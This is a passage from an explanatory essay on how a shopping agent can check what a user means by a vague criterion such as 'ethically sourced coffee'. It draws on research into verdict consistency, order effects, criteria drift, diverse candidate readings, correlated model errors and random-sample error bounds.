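Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Nobody else knows what a shopper means, so a second person can't settle their disagreements with the agent. The shopper and the agent can still judge each case separately, and the agent can ask another question when they disagree.

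The agent could also present both verdicts without saying which is its own: "Some buyers would accept this farm for its clean record, and others would reject it because it has no certificate." Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with a reason for each, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came on questions the model got right, and the improvement on those it got wrong was not significant. Offering both verdicts may help a user who is stuck, but it hasn't been shown to protect them from the agent's influence.

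### How much extra work it is

Asking first makes the user think about each case instead of just approving a verdict, but it may take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling emotions in texts took about 50% longer when they couldn't see a model's labels. However, the radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Lungren and colleagues, 2022) took no longer when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's. Schroeder and colleagues' participants were faster without suggestions, taking 54 seconds per excerpt compared with 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because those who saw suggestions also had to rate them.

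The increase in time therefore seems to be between zero and 50%. For four coffees at 30 seconds each, that is at most one extra minute, which is reasonable when setting up a standing order, though perhaps not when buying a single bag of coffee.

How the agent handles disagreement may matter more. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those participants marked fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Still, if users have to justify every "no" but not every "yes", they will probably say "yes" too often.

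### Asking first, then revealing

A procedure that fits this evidence has four steps:

1. The agent chooses the coffees and records its own verdict on each. If it waited for the user's answers, a language model might simply agree with them.
2. It describes the coffees in one mixed list, with the same kinds of facts about each, and asks for "yes", "no" or "not sure".
3. It saves the answers and then reveals its own verdicts, starting with any that differ from the user's.
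4. For each difference, it offers a one-line explanation and asks whether it has a fact wrong or has misunderstood what the user wants.

The list headed "coffees I would leave out" belongs in step 3, because in step 2 the heading would reveal the agent's verdict. Putting the coffees the agent favours at the top would also reveal it.

Showing verdicts first still makes sense when the user only needs to predict what the agent will do, as a passenger needs to predict what a car will do. It also makes sense when the user has already settled the criterion and wants to see how the agent applies it to new stock.

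Some users will change their minds in step 4. Suppose the user accepts the family farm, learns that the agent would have excluded it for lacking a certificate, and replies that certificates probably do matter. The user may have remembered something important, or may just be deferring to the agent. The agent should keep both answers and ask about another uncertified farm with a clean record, this time without revealing its verdict.

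## How far can the user's verdicts on borderline cases be relied on?

Suppose the user accepts the farm with the suspended certificate on Monday and rejects a nearly identical farm on Thursday. The agent may have overlooked a difference that matters to the user. But the verdicts can also conflict for three other reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Example | What happens if the agent asks again | What the agent should do |
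|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | The user overlooks the word "suspended" | The user corrects the verdict | Point out the conflict and replace the wrong verdict |
| No settled answer | The user knows the facts, but nothing they want decides whether a suspended certificate counts | Either verdict may come back | Keep both verdicts and treat the case as open |
| A change of mind | The user reads about how certifiers handle appeals and decides that suspensions matter | The new verdict stays, and verdicts on similar farms change too | Adopt the new reading and recheck earlier verdicts |

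An agent that treats every conflict as a slip will keep asking the user to correct answers that weren't mistakes, but if it always assumes a change of mind, it will rewrite its rule each time the user misreads a line. It can rarely tell the cause from a single conflict, so it helps to know how steady people's verdicts usually are.

### How often people repeat a verdict

*The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1978 study in which the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people whether various items belonged to everyday categories, yes or no, and repeated the questions some weeks later. The items people disagreed about, such as whether an olive is a fruit, were also the ones on which individuals tended to change their answers. If people had disagreed about olives only because they understood "fruit" in two different ways, each person would have given the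 same answer both times, so an olive is a borderline case and not just a distinguishing example.

Hampton and colleagues then ran a similar test in which 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Among students who could answer only "true" or "false", 82% of verdicts on category membership stayed the same. Roughly 30 of the 50 category statements were meant to be clear. If the students repeated all of their verdicts on those, they repeated only about 11 of the other 20, which is hardly better than chance. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since people also change some of their verdicts on clear statements.

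Researchers who have people label text often check whether different people agree. *Consistency is Key*, a systematic review by Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), found that they rarely report whether the same person gives the same label twice.

### Verdicts that depend on the order of the cases

The cases that come before a borderline case can affect the verdict on it. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) had people categorise coloured squares that ran from green to blue or from yellow to orange. People gave up the first colour word sooner than they would have if they had started from the other end. The researchers had been looking for the opposite effect, hysteresis, in which people hold on to the first word for longer. The early switch happened both when people chose between two colour names and when they said yes or no to a single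 name. It didn't happen when they matched colours, which suggests that the effect comes from applying the words and not from seeing the squares.

In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, the philosopher Diana Raffman argues that if ordinary colour words name colours, and their use shifts with the order of the cases, then colours can't be physical or otherwise objective. A shopping agent needs only the weaker conclusion that the user may have no exact cut-off for it to find.

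Suppose a baker's agent asks the baker about flour suppliers in order of how many of their deliveries arrive on time. The table gives invented cut-offs for a baker who switches verdicts early, like the people in the colour experiment, and for one who shows hysteresis.

| Order of the suppliers | Cut-off if the baker switches early | Cut-off if the baker shows hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| From 99% on time downwards | 92% | 88% |
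| From 80% on time upwards | 88% | 92% |

It is unclear which effect to expect for a word like "reliable". In both columns, though, an agent that starts at the top and works down gets one clean cut-off and no sign that starting at the bottom would have given a different one. Working down is a natural order for an agent to use, because it starts with a supplier the user will obviously accept and makes the record a little worse each time.

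The agent can approach the boundary from both sides instead. If the two cut-offs differ by four percentage points, the baker's verdicts in that range depend partly on the order, and the agent shouldn't treat either cut-off as exact. Shuffling the suppliers is simpler and stops the errors from all going in one direction, but a single shuffled list doesn't show how wide that range is.

### A blur between a 5 and a 7

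In 1992 Lang and Baum tried to train a program to recognise handwritten digits by asking people about images the program generated. The learning method, which Baum had published the year before, relied on correct answers. But Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the images were typically something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

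The blur didn't look like anything a person would write, and it had no right answer. A current language model can largely avoid the first fault, because it can describe a plausible farm in readable sentences. In their GATE experiment, Li and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make its edge cases informative but easy to answer. That instruction is sensible when the aim is to separate readings, because it steers the model towards clear-cut distinguishing examples like the family farm.

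A clearly written case can still have the second fault. "The certifier suspended the farm's certificate in March, and the farm has appealed" is easy to understand, but the user may still have no settled view of whether the farm qualifies. Clear writing may even make it harder to notice that the case has no answer, because an unclear description is at least visibly unclear. A model that tries to write a difficult case can also include too many doubts, as with the farm that combines a suspended certificate, an anonymous complaint, a disputed bonus and provisional approval. The agent can't tell which of the four doubts decided the user's verdict on that farm. It would do better to take a farm that is otherwise clear and make one thing doubtful.

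The GATE experiment didn't test whether people would give the same verdicts on its model-written edge cases a week later. An agent's builder could find out with little effort by asking some users to judge the same ten cases twice.

### When the criterion changes during the check

Some changes in verdict have a pattern. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" for changes in what a person has in mind while labelling examples. For instance, someone sorting web pages into "about travel" and "not about travel" may not have thought about airport hotels until one appears.

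*Better Machine Learning Through Data*, a talk by one of the researchers (Amershi, 2016), reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels. If slips and unsettled cases were the only causes, about as many labels should have changed from yes to no as from no to yes. For example, an expert who changed 30 labels from yes to no and only 7 from no to yes would probably have become stricter. A statistical test found a significant imbalance for six of the nine experts.

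A shopper who judges four coffees won't produce enough data for such a test. Even if all the changes go in one direction, there must be at least six before the probability of that happening by chance falls below 5%. An agent with a standing order could collect six changes over a year or two if it keeps the old verdicts.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort items into named groups within the yes and no piles. In Amershi's example, someone deciding which pages are about cats puts the lions in one group and the cat posters in another. If they later decide that lions don't count, they can move the whole group at once. People revised their labels more often with this method, but the labels were more consistent, and people preferred it to ordinary labelling. A shopping agent could keep a group called "suspended certificates" and ask about the whole group when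 the user's verdict on one member changes.

Shankar and colleagues (2024) saw similar changes in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of a tool called EvalGen. Nine experienced developers wrote criteria for a language model's output, graded examples as good or bad, and received automatic checks that were supposed to match their grades. Grading changed the criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Participants sometimes wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first rejected any list of names that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the lists varied, they decided that only most of the entries had to be proper nouns.

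Participants needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade some outputs to work out their criteria. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. An agent that shows the user's previous answers next to each new question could encourage the same behaviour, which would make the verdicts look more stable than the user's opinion is.

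Shankar and colleagues suspect that the criteria would have kept drifting even with more grading, because people were adapting their standards to whatever the model produced. They compare this to the law, where judges keep refining a standard as new cases arrive.

### Do examples distort what the user wanted?

If standards adapt to the examples, whoever picks the examples has some influence over the standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, but raises the question of how much of this was genuine drift rather than a reaction to those particular outputs. Language models in the study also tended to base their criteria on the output in front of them. This is a reason to doubt that the people's changes were genuine drift, since a model can fit its criteria to a sample without discovering any underlying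 preference.

The same thing could happen in a coffee shop. Suppose the user at first wants growers to receive a good price, but looks through forty coffees and finds none whose growers are paid well. They may then accept one whose growers are paid slightly better than the rest. If the agent concludes that "ethically sourced" allows low pay, it will keep buying that coffee even after one with better pay for growers becomes available.

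The opposite view is that the user had no complete standard to distort, and that examples help them form one. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method for language models on this idea. It describes someone who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which tone, so asking them at the start wouldn't have helped. A very emotional draft feels like too much, and a toned-down version feels too distant. After several more attempts, they realise they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

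To train models for such conversations, they used a simulated user with a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific. The simulated user can mention a wish only after discovering it, which happens when the model asks about that specific wish or shows a draft that satisfies it. Near misses can also add up to a discovery. In creative writing, without help, the small model Qwen3-8B uncovered 35.2% of the scored wishes. That rose to 39.0% with instructions to help the user explore, and to 45.2% after full training. The same instructions made Llama 3.1 8B do worse, mainly because it asked questions that the simulated user couldn't yet answer instead of offering options.

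These results can't settle the dispute about distortion because the simulation doesn't allow for it. Kim and colleagues state that the model can reveal only possibilities the user is already disposed toward, and that the simulated user never abandons a wish after discovering it. The advantage of concrete options over open questions also comes partly from the simulation's design.

In a test with real people, 75 participants each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference, which supports the assumption that people mostly refine their wishes. But people also wouldn't show a reversal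 if a model had steered them towards a wish and they stayed happy with it.

The GATE experiment provides more direct evidence against distortion. Li and colleagues compared the test verdicts of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written a paragraph on their own, and found no measurable shift, as there should have been if the questions had pushed people towards particular preferences. However, only 20 to 30 people used each method in each task. With 25 people in each of two groups, the share who say yes to a given question has to differ by about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pooling many questions makes the comparison more sensitive, but shifts in opposite directions could still cancel out. The result therefore makes a large, general push unlikely, but provides little evidence about a push on one borderline case.

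An agent should check whether a new verdict holds beyond the examples that prompted it. In the coffee shop, the agent could describe a similar farm that pays well and ask whether the user would still count the low-paying farm as ethically sourced if coffee from both were for sale. A user who had only settled for the best available option will probably return to the old standard. But if the user has decided that safe working conditions matter more than pay, they will keep the new verdict, and the agent should adopt it even though the examples helped produce it.

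### Ways to get steadier answers

Letting the user answer "cannot say" should, in theory, make the remaining answers more consistent, since people no longer have to guess. Hampton and colleagues tested this by giving half their students three options: completely sure the statement is true, completely sure it is false, or not completely sure.

| Kind of statement | Consistency after a week, two options | Consistency after a week, three options |
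|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% |
| Category membership | 82% | 81% |

The third option helped with facts but not with categories. Hampton and colleagues had predicted the result for categories from a model in which people check whether an item is similar enough to the category to pass a threshold. Adding a third option replaces one threshold with two, and people are as inconsistent about what is clearly a fruit as about what is a fruit. Later experiments in the same paper found no benefit for other kinds of conceptual knowledge or for questions about personal identity.

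Whether something is "ethically sourced" depends on both the facts and what the category covers, so an agent should offer an unsure user two answers. If the user picks "I'd need to know more about the farm", the agent does research, and the user's next verdict will probably be firmer. If the user picks "I know enough and it could go either way", the case is borderline, though the user may feel surer about it next week.

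Admitting doubt still helps the agent, even if it doesn't make the user's other verdicts steadier. Angluin and colleagues compared learners that sometimes hear "I don't know" with learners that sometimes hear a wrong answer. If a program can learn a kind of concept efficiently despite wrong answers, it can also do so despite "I don't know" answers. For at least one kind of concept, the number of questions needed grows far faster with wrong answers. But their proofs assume that the learner can submit a complete rule and get a reliable counterexample if the rule is wrong, which a shopper can't provide.

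The agent could also repeat a question, but this doesn't help if the user makes the same mistake each time. Angluin and colleagues point out that the learner then has to rely on groups of related questions. A shopper who hears the same question twice in a minute will probably remember the first answer and repeat it. The agent should therefore wait for the next order or use a mirrored case, which raises the same doubt from the other side. For example, after asking about a mostly good farm with a suspended certificate, it could ask about a farm that the user rejected for having no certificate and that now has one with the same suspension.

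Asking the user for a reason is often the quickest way to tell the three causes apart. If the certificate is suspended, "Because it's certified" reveals a slip. "I hadn't thought about appeals before" suggests a change of mind, and "I suppose it's close enough" suggests that the matter isn't settled. Some EvalGen participants used similarly tentative phrases, such as "I guess", when grading.

Reasons can mislead, though, because people leave out what seems obvious to them. All nine EvalGen users had a criterion that ruled out hashtags, and two of them received the same automatic check, which looked for the hashtag symbol. One accepted "Nike" in the output as long as the symbol was gone, while the other didn't want "Nike" there if it came from a hashtag. Either of them could honestly have given "It has a hashtag" as a reason. When a reason and a verdict seem to conflict, the agent should ask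 about another case rather than just follow the reason.

### The band of cases to refer back

None of these remedies will give the user a firm verdict on every case, but the agent doesn't need one. It can accept some cases, reject others and refer those in between back to the user. If the baker twice accepts a supplier that is on time for 95% of deliveries, twice rejects one at 85% and gives mixed answers at 90%, the agent should refer any supplier between 85% and 95%, not just the one at 90%, because a baker who is unsure about 90% today could be unsure about 92% next week.

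Only borderline cases can reveal this band. Suppose the user accepts two distinguishing examples, the family farm and the hillside farm, which identifies their reading as R, no credible reports of labour abuse. Both farms are easy to judge because neither has any reports against it, so the agent can't learn from these answers how to treat an anonymous complaint, a report from twelve years ago or an allegation against a neighbouring farm with the same owner. An agent that asked only about distinguishing examples could have the right reading and still decide all of these cases by itself. To find out where R becomes unclear, it has to show the user cases that are doubtful under R and see whether the verdicts waver.

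Angluin and colleagues describe two ways of treating such cases. In one, the learner may classify anything that got an "I don't know" either way, because if people can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the program calls it. The other, from a 1994 paper by Frazier and others, requires the learner to reproduce all three answers: yes, no and "I don't know". The second suits a purchasing agent better, because a user may care a great deal about who decides whether to ignore a complaint of forced labour.

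Frazier and others also require the teacher's doubts to be consistent, so the teacher can't be unsure about a case that their other answers already settle. If the baker accepts a supplier at 90%, they shouldn't be unsure about an otherwise identical one at 93%. If they are, the agent should check for a mistake or for a second feature that matters to the baker, such as the quality of the flour.

How wide the band should be depends on what mistakes cost. Let q be the probability that the user would accept a case, A the cost of a false acceptance, B the cost of a false rejection and c the cost of asking. Accepting the case without asking has an expected cost of (1 − q)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of qB. The agent should refer the case back if asking is cheaper than both:

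c < (1 − q)A and c < qB

If a false acceptance costs the shopper $10, a false rejection $2 and a question 50 cents, the agent should ask whenever q is between 25% and 95%. Because the shopper minds a bad coffee more than a missed one, the agent should ask even about a coffee that the user has a 90% chance of accepting. For a charity that must not overlook anyone in urgent need, the costs of the two errors might be reversed, and the agent should then ask whenever q is between 5% and 75%.

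The formula treats the user's reply as the correct answer. When a case has no settled answer, the reply is closer to a decision than to a report of what the user already thought. The agent should record it as a decision, apply it to that purchase and be cautious about extending it to the whole range of borderline cases.

A shopper who wants one kilo of coffee may never need to hear about the band, because the agent can buy a coffee that clearly qualifies. A wholesaler with 5,000 products can't avoid the band this way. If 3% of them fall in it, the agent has 150 questions, too many to ask one by one. Named groups help here too. If 90 of the 150 products come from farms with suspended certificates, the wholesaler can settle those with one decision about suspensions and judge the other 60 individually.

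## What can still be wrong after the user has approved every example?

Suppose the user has judged a dozen coffees, and the agent's verdicts now match theirs on every one. The monthly order can still go wrong in four ways. The user may understand the criterion in a way the agent never considered, or the agent may have drawn the wrong lesson from a correction. The agent may also apply the agreed rule to only some coffees, or apply it correctly to false information.

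### A reading nobody proposed

Questions that separate C, R, P and S can't show that the user holds a fifth reading. This is why the shopper who wanted a certificate, a clean record and good pay ended up with S, the seller's code. Socrates avoided such errors only because its tests always included the right program.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) addressed the same problem in image classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, every photo of a cow shows it on grass and every photo of a camel shows it on sand. A program can sort these photos perfectly by animal or by background, and ordinary training tends to produce one that uses the more prominent feature. The two rules would give different answers for a photo of a cow in the desert, but the program needs to have learned both before it can ask about that photo.

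Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several heads, which are separate classifiers that share most of their machinery. Every head must label the training photos correctly. On a second set of photos, which has no labels, training pushes the heads towards verdicts that are statistically independent. The method minimises:

Σ error(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ penalty(fᵢ)

Here error(fᵢ) measures head i's mistakes on the labelled photos. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' verdicts on the unlabelled photos, which is zero when knowing one verdict doesn't help predict the other. The penalty stops a head from giving every photo the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. Rewarding disagreement instead wouldn't work, because one head could reverse every verdict of another while using the same feature. A person then labels a few of the photos on which the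 heads disagree most, and the software keeps the most accurate head.

In one test, the training pictures always showed water birds on water and land birds on land. Lee and colleagues scored each method on the kind of picture it handled worst, such as water birds on land. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads. Two networks trained in the ordinary way scored 34.8%, and using labels to choose between such networks raised this to only 36.0%, because they classified pictures in the same way. DivDis produced more varied candidates, and with four labels it beat two other methods that used 128.

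A longer list of candidates also takes few extra answers. Lee and colleagues prove that, to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have this many randomly chosen labels:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. With a gap of 20 percentage points and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 254 labels for four heads and 289 for eight. These are cautious guarantees, and in one experiment a single well-chosen label was enough. Because doubling the number of heads adds only 35 labels, an agent has little reason to keep its list of readings short to save the user's time.

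Even a longer list may not include the right reading. Lee and colleagues tried DivDis on composite pictures in which any of four small images could predict the label. With four heads, the best one scored 99.4% on the handwritten digits, but on the photos of objects the best score was 53.4%, barely above guessing. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that more than two candidates didn't meaningfully improve results in their tests. They also point out that the second stage can't make up for a first stage that never finds the right candidate.

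Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix of unlabelled pictures didn't suit the method. A shopping agent depends on its stock in the same way, which is another reason to look at other shops' coffees or invent some.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that keeps all the heads and changes how much each one counts. A head that disagrees with one of the user's verdicts keeps about 37% of its weight relative to a head that agrees, so one mistaken verdict doesn't eliminate the right reading. But reweighting can't recover a preference that no combination of the heads can express. When the goal was to prefer harmless answers, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model retrained on such preferences reached 73.3%.

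### Asking the same model again, or asking others

An agent that asks a language model five times what "ethically sourced" means may get the certificate reading all five times. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, studied this tendency in models that turn plain-language requests into database queries. One request was for the average rental price per day. If one $6 film rents for two days and another $6 film rents for six days, averaging their daily prices gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50.

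Four models received 204 requests, each with two valid interpretations, and a prompt that told them to include a query for any other supported interpretation. Even on requests where a model could compute both interpretations, it returned both only 15% to 58% of the time. When a model left one out, it could compute the missing one 72% to 94% of the time if asked for it alone, so the models mostly had the ability but didn't mention the choice.

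Repeated sampling didn't fix this. On 55 of the requests, five samples from the same model included both interpretations at most 14 times. A single answer from Claude Sonnet 5.5 included both 34 times when the model also had to state its assumptions. Xu and colleagues had more success when the model first decided, in a separate step, whether the request left a choice open and listed the interpretations, then answered each one in its own call. This raised the share of open requests that had every interpretation answered by 29 to 63 points compared with giving a single answer. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instead trained models to list interpretations, rewarding them for covering the valid ones and for not inventing others when the request was clear.

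A shopping agent can likewise ask for a list of possible rules before it judges any coffee. But Xu and colleagues knew which two interpretations to look for in each request, and nobody has a complete list of interpretations of "ethically sourced".

Other models may supply readings that the first one missed. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that models facing the same question can recognise different valid answers, and that more capable models tend to recognise more. But models also share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had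 an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

An agent should therefore collect readings from several models without taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), yet for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, and the models' answers alone did not show which one to trust. With a vague criterion, the user's verdicts on distinguishing examples can show which of the collected readings fits.

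People may add more variety than models do. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) represented answers to the same open-ended prompts as numerical vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 meaning that two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

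Such scores measure wording and style as well as ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier study of this kind and found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still counted as similar under its threshold. The paper also collected 750 metaphors for time, of which 80.5% included a river. However, 132 of the responses offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the collection appeared only in those responses, so the rarer ideas came mostly from models that gave several answers at once.

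An agent can easily find human readings in product reviews, consumer complaints and the corrections of earlier customers. For example, the coffee buyers who sued Starbucks in Washington State described a reading close to R in their complaint.

### When "none of these" isn't enough

A multiple-choice question can include "none of these". FlashProg's questions did this in effect by letting people reject both selections. This helps, but a list still influences people even when they can give an answer that isn't on it. Pew Research Center (2025) describes a poll after the 2008 American presidential election that asked which issue had mattered most to people's vote. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% chose it, although they could volunteer another issue. When people had to answer in their own words, 35% named it. An agent should therefore ask what matters to the user before it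 shows any readings of the criterion.

Language models also underuse the "none of the above" option. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models chose it in only 3% to 61% of the cases where it was correct, and never where a solution existed. A builder who tests an agent on simulated users could therefore overestimate how complete the agent's list of readings is.

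Verdicts that fit none of the agent's candidate readings can also reveal that a reading is missing, but only if the agent asks more questions than it needs to tell the candidates apart. Suppose it has four candidates. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible patterns of answers, so if each candidate predicts a different pattern, every user will seem to hold one of them. A third question raises the number of patterns to eight, and the candidates can match at most half of those. If a user's verdicts bore no relation to the candidates, the chance that one would still fit after k questions would be at most 4/2ᵏ, which is 25% for four questions and 12.5% for five. A missing reading will usually resemble one of the candidates, so it will be harder to notice than these figures suggest.

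### The wrong lesson from a correction

Suppose the agent applies C and the user overrules it on the family farm, which pays well and has a clean record but no certificate. The agent could conclude that certificates don't matter, that small farms don't need one, that good pay makes up for not having one, or that this farm is an exception. The agent will accept the family farm under any of these rules, so showing the user that example again can't reveal which rule it learned.

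Two fresh cases, both uncertified with clean records, can separate the four rules:

| Rule the agent might learn | Large estate with good pay | Small farm with low pay |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates don't matter | yes | yes |
| Good pay makes up for a missing certificate | yes | no |
| Small farms don't need a certificate | no | yes |
| The family farm is an exception | no | no |

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that generalised from simulated expert corrections on 299 questions by turning them into reusable rules. On 1,201 other questions, its F1 rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 of those questions, about a class of drugs called anti-VEGF agents, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring group. This drop was not visible in the overall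 average. After a correction, an agent should therefore also recheck similar cases that it used to get right.

### Agreement created by examples

A builder might try to prevent wrong lessons by giving the agent a longer specification with worked examples, and take agreement among several models as a good sign. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested how informative such agreement is. The study asked models what kind of condition a rule contains, not whether a particular case meets it. For example, a fixed check can settle whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but somebody has to judge whether a disclosure is "adequate".

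Four models sorted conditions from several rule sets, including the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Given a short definition, they were not unanimous on 65% of the AI Act conditions and 52% of the FINRA ones. Rhodes then gave them a four-step procedure, five rules for difficult cases and eight worked examples. Those shares fell by 30.9 and 19.6 percentage points, respectively.

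With the longer instructions, the models agreed unanimously on 71 conditions they had previously disputed, but only 57.7% of those answers were correct. Where the models had agreed without the extra help, 88.8% were correct. The disputed conditions were harder, so a fairer comparison is with the models' earlier majority vote on the same 71, which was correct 49.3% of the time. The instructions did help, but labeling all 71 checkable would have been correct 74.6% of the time.

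Rhodes then replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones and changed nothing else. The models then agreed on a partly different set of conditions. Of the conditions that became unanimous with at least one set of examples, 63.3% did so with both. Accuracy on the newly agreed conditions was 75.9% with the new examples, compared with 57.7% with the original ones.

Agreement among four models that read the same examples isn't independent confirmation, because the examples can lead them all to the same mistake. In nearly all the errors in this study, the models recommended judgement where a fixed check would do. Likewise, if a coffee agent's prompt includes eight farms the user has judged, every model it consults could give the same wrong verdict on a ninth. The user's verdict on that farm would be better evidence than the models' agreement.

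The two sets of examples settled different conditions, but the 18-point gap between them is less certain. The gap could be due partly to chance (p = 0.031) and partly to the difference in conditions, and Rhodes used labels assigned by a language model as the correct answers. On 73 rules from a working credit agent, the longer instructions left overall disagreement at 33%, although 12 conditions became unanimous and 12 others became disputed.

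### One rule, uneven verdicts

A language model that has the right rule can still apply it differently to similar cases. It might reject a farm where "inspectors found children working" but accept one where "minors were present during the harvest". Rhodes measured a related kind of instability by putting neutral wording around a condition and asking the models to classify it again. Claude Opus changed its answer 33% of the time on disputed conditions and 5% of the time on clear ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 7%. Two other models, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1, changed their answers much less often in this test.

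An agent can run a similar test without asking the user. It rewords a listing or reorders the facts in it, then checks whether its own verdict changes. A verdict can pass this test and still be wrong. When Rhodes had a model extract the same facts five times, its readings were perfectly consistent for 9 of 13 conditions that a fixed check could settle, and for 5 of 7 that needed judgement.

The agent can avoid some unevenness by using ordinary code wherever the rule allows it, for instance to compare a certificate's expiry date with today's. It should also keep the user's original wording when it records which interpretation they chose. Many systems rewrite the whole request instead, and Xu and colleagues found that this can change a formula or drop part of what the user asked for. Keeping the request word for word and adding the choice as one clause raised accuracy by 8.5 to 10.5 points.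 For the coffee order, the agent would keep "a kilo of ethically sourced coffee every month, under $20" and add "reject any farm with a credible report of labour abuse".

### The right rule and the wrong facts

Suppose the user means R and the agent applies R consistently. The agent searches for reports of labour abuse at a farm, finds none and buys the coffee. But reports might exist in Portuguese or under the name of the farm's owner, or no inspector may ever have visited. If the agent had told the user that this farm had a "clean record", the user would have approved it, and both would have relied on the same false description.

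The source of each fact therefore matters as much as the rule. Rhodes gives the example of a credit agent that must not set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so checking the rule by reading the field would only show what the agent recorded.

Rhodes' remedy, COVER, accepts an automatic check only if it reads facts that the agent can't write, responds to changes in those facts and gives the same result when the record is reworded. If a fact is missing, the condition goes to a judge. All four models had wrongly called seven of the credit agent's conditions checkable, and COVER rejected five of those seven. With this precaution, COVER replaced only 27.4% of the calls to a judge, while relying on the models' unanimous answers would have replaced 56.2%.

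A coffee agent could apply the same principle by checking the certifier's register instead of relying on the logo on the listing or its own notes from last month. It should also tell the user whether inspectors visited and found no abuse, or a search found no reports of it.

### What a clean random sample proves

Random cases can expose a misreading that nobody anticipated, but a clean result only limits how common the mismatches are. The 95% bound is the disagreement rate d at which n random cases would show no mismatch only 5% of the time:

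(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, and ln(1 − d) is close to −d when d is small.

| Random cases without a mismatch | Exact 95% bound on the disagreement rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the sample can't show that. In a small shop the bound is slightly tighter. If the user judges ten of forty coffees at random and agrees with the agent on all ten, the agent can rule out ten or more mismatches in the whole shop, but not nine.

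The bound applies only to cases drawn at random from the stock the agent will choose from. Ten distinguishing examples don't count towards it, however informative they are, because they weren't drawn at random. The bound may not hold next year, since the stock may have changed. It also includes mismatches where the user made a mistake or had no settled view.

An overall bound on the error rate can also be misleading when few products qualify. Suppose a wholesaler's agent accepts 250 of 5,000 products, and the user agrees with its decisions on a random 50 of the 5,000. The bound is about 6%, or 300 products, so all 250 acceptances could still be wrong. The agent should sample the accepted and excluded products separately. If the user agrees with 30 random decisions from each list, the bound is about 10% of each, or 25 accepted products and 475 excluded ones.

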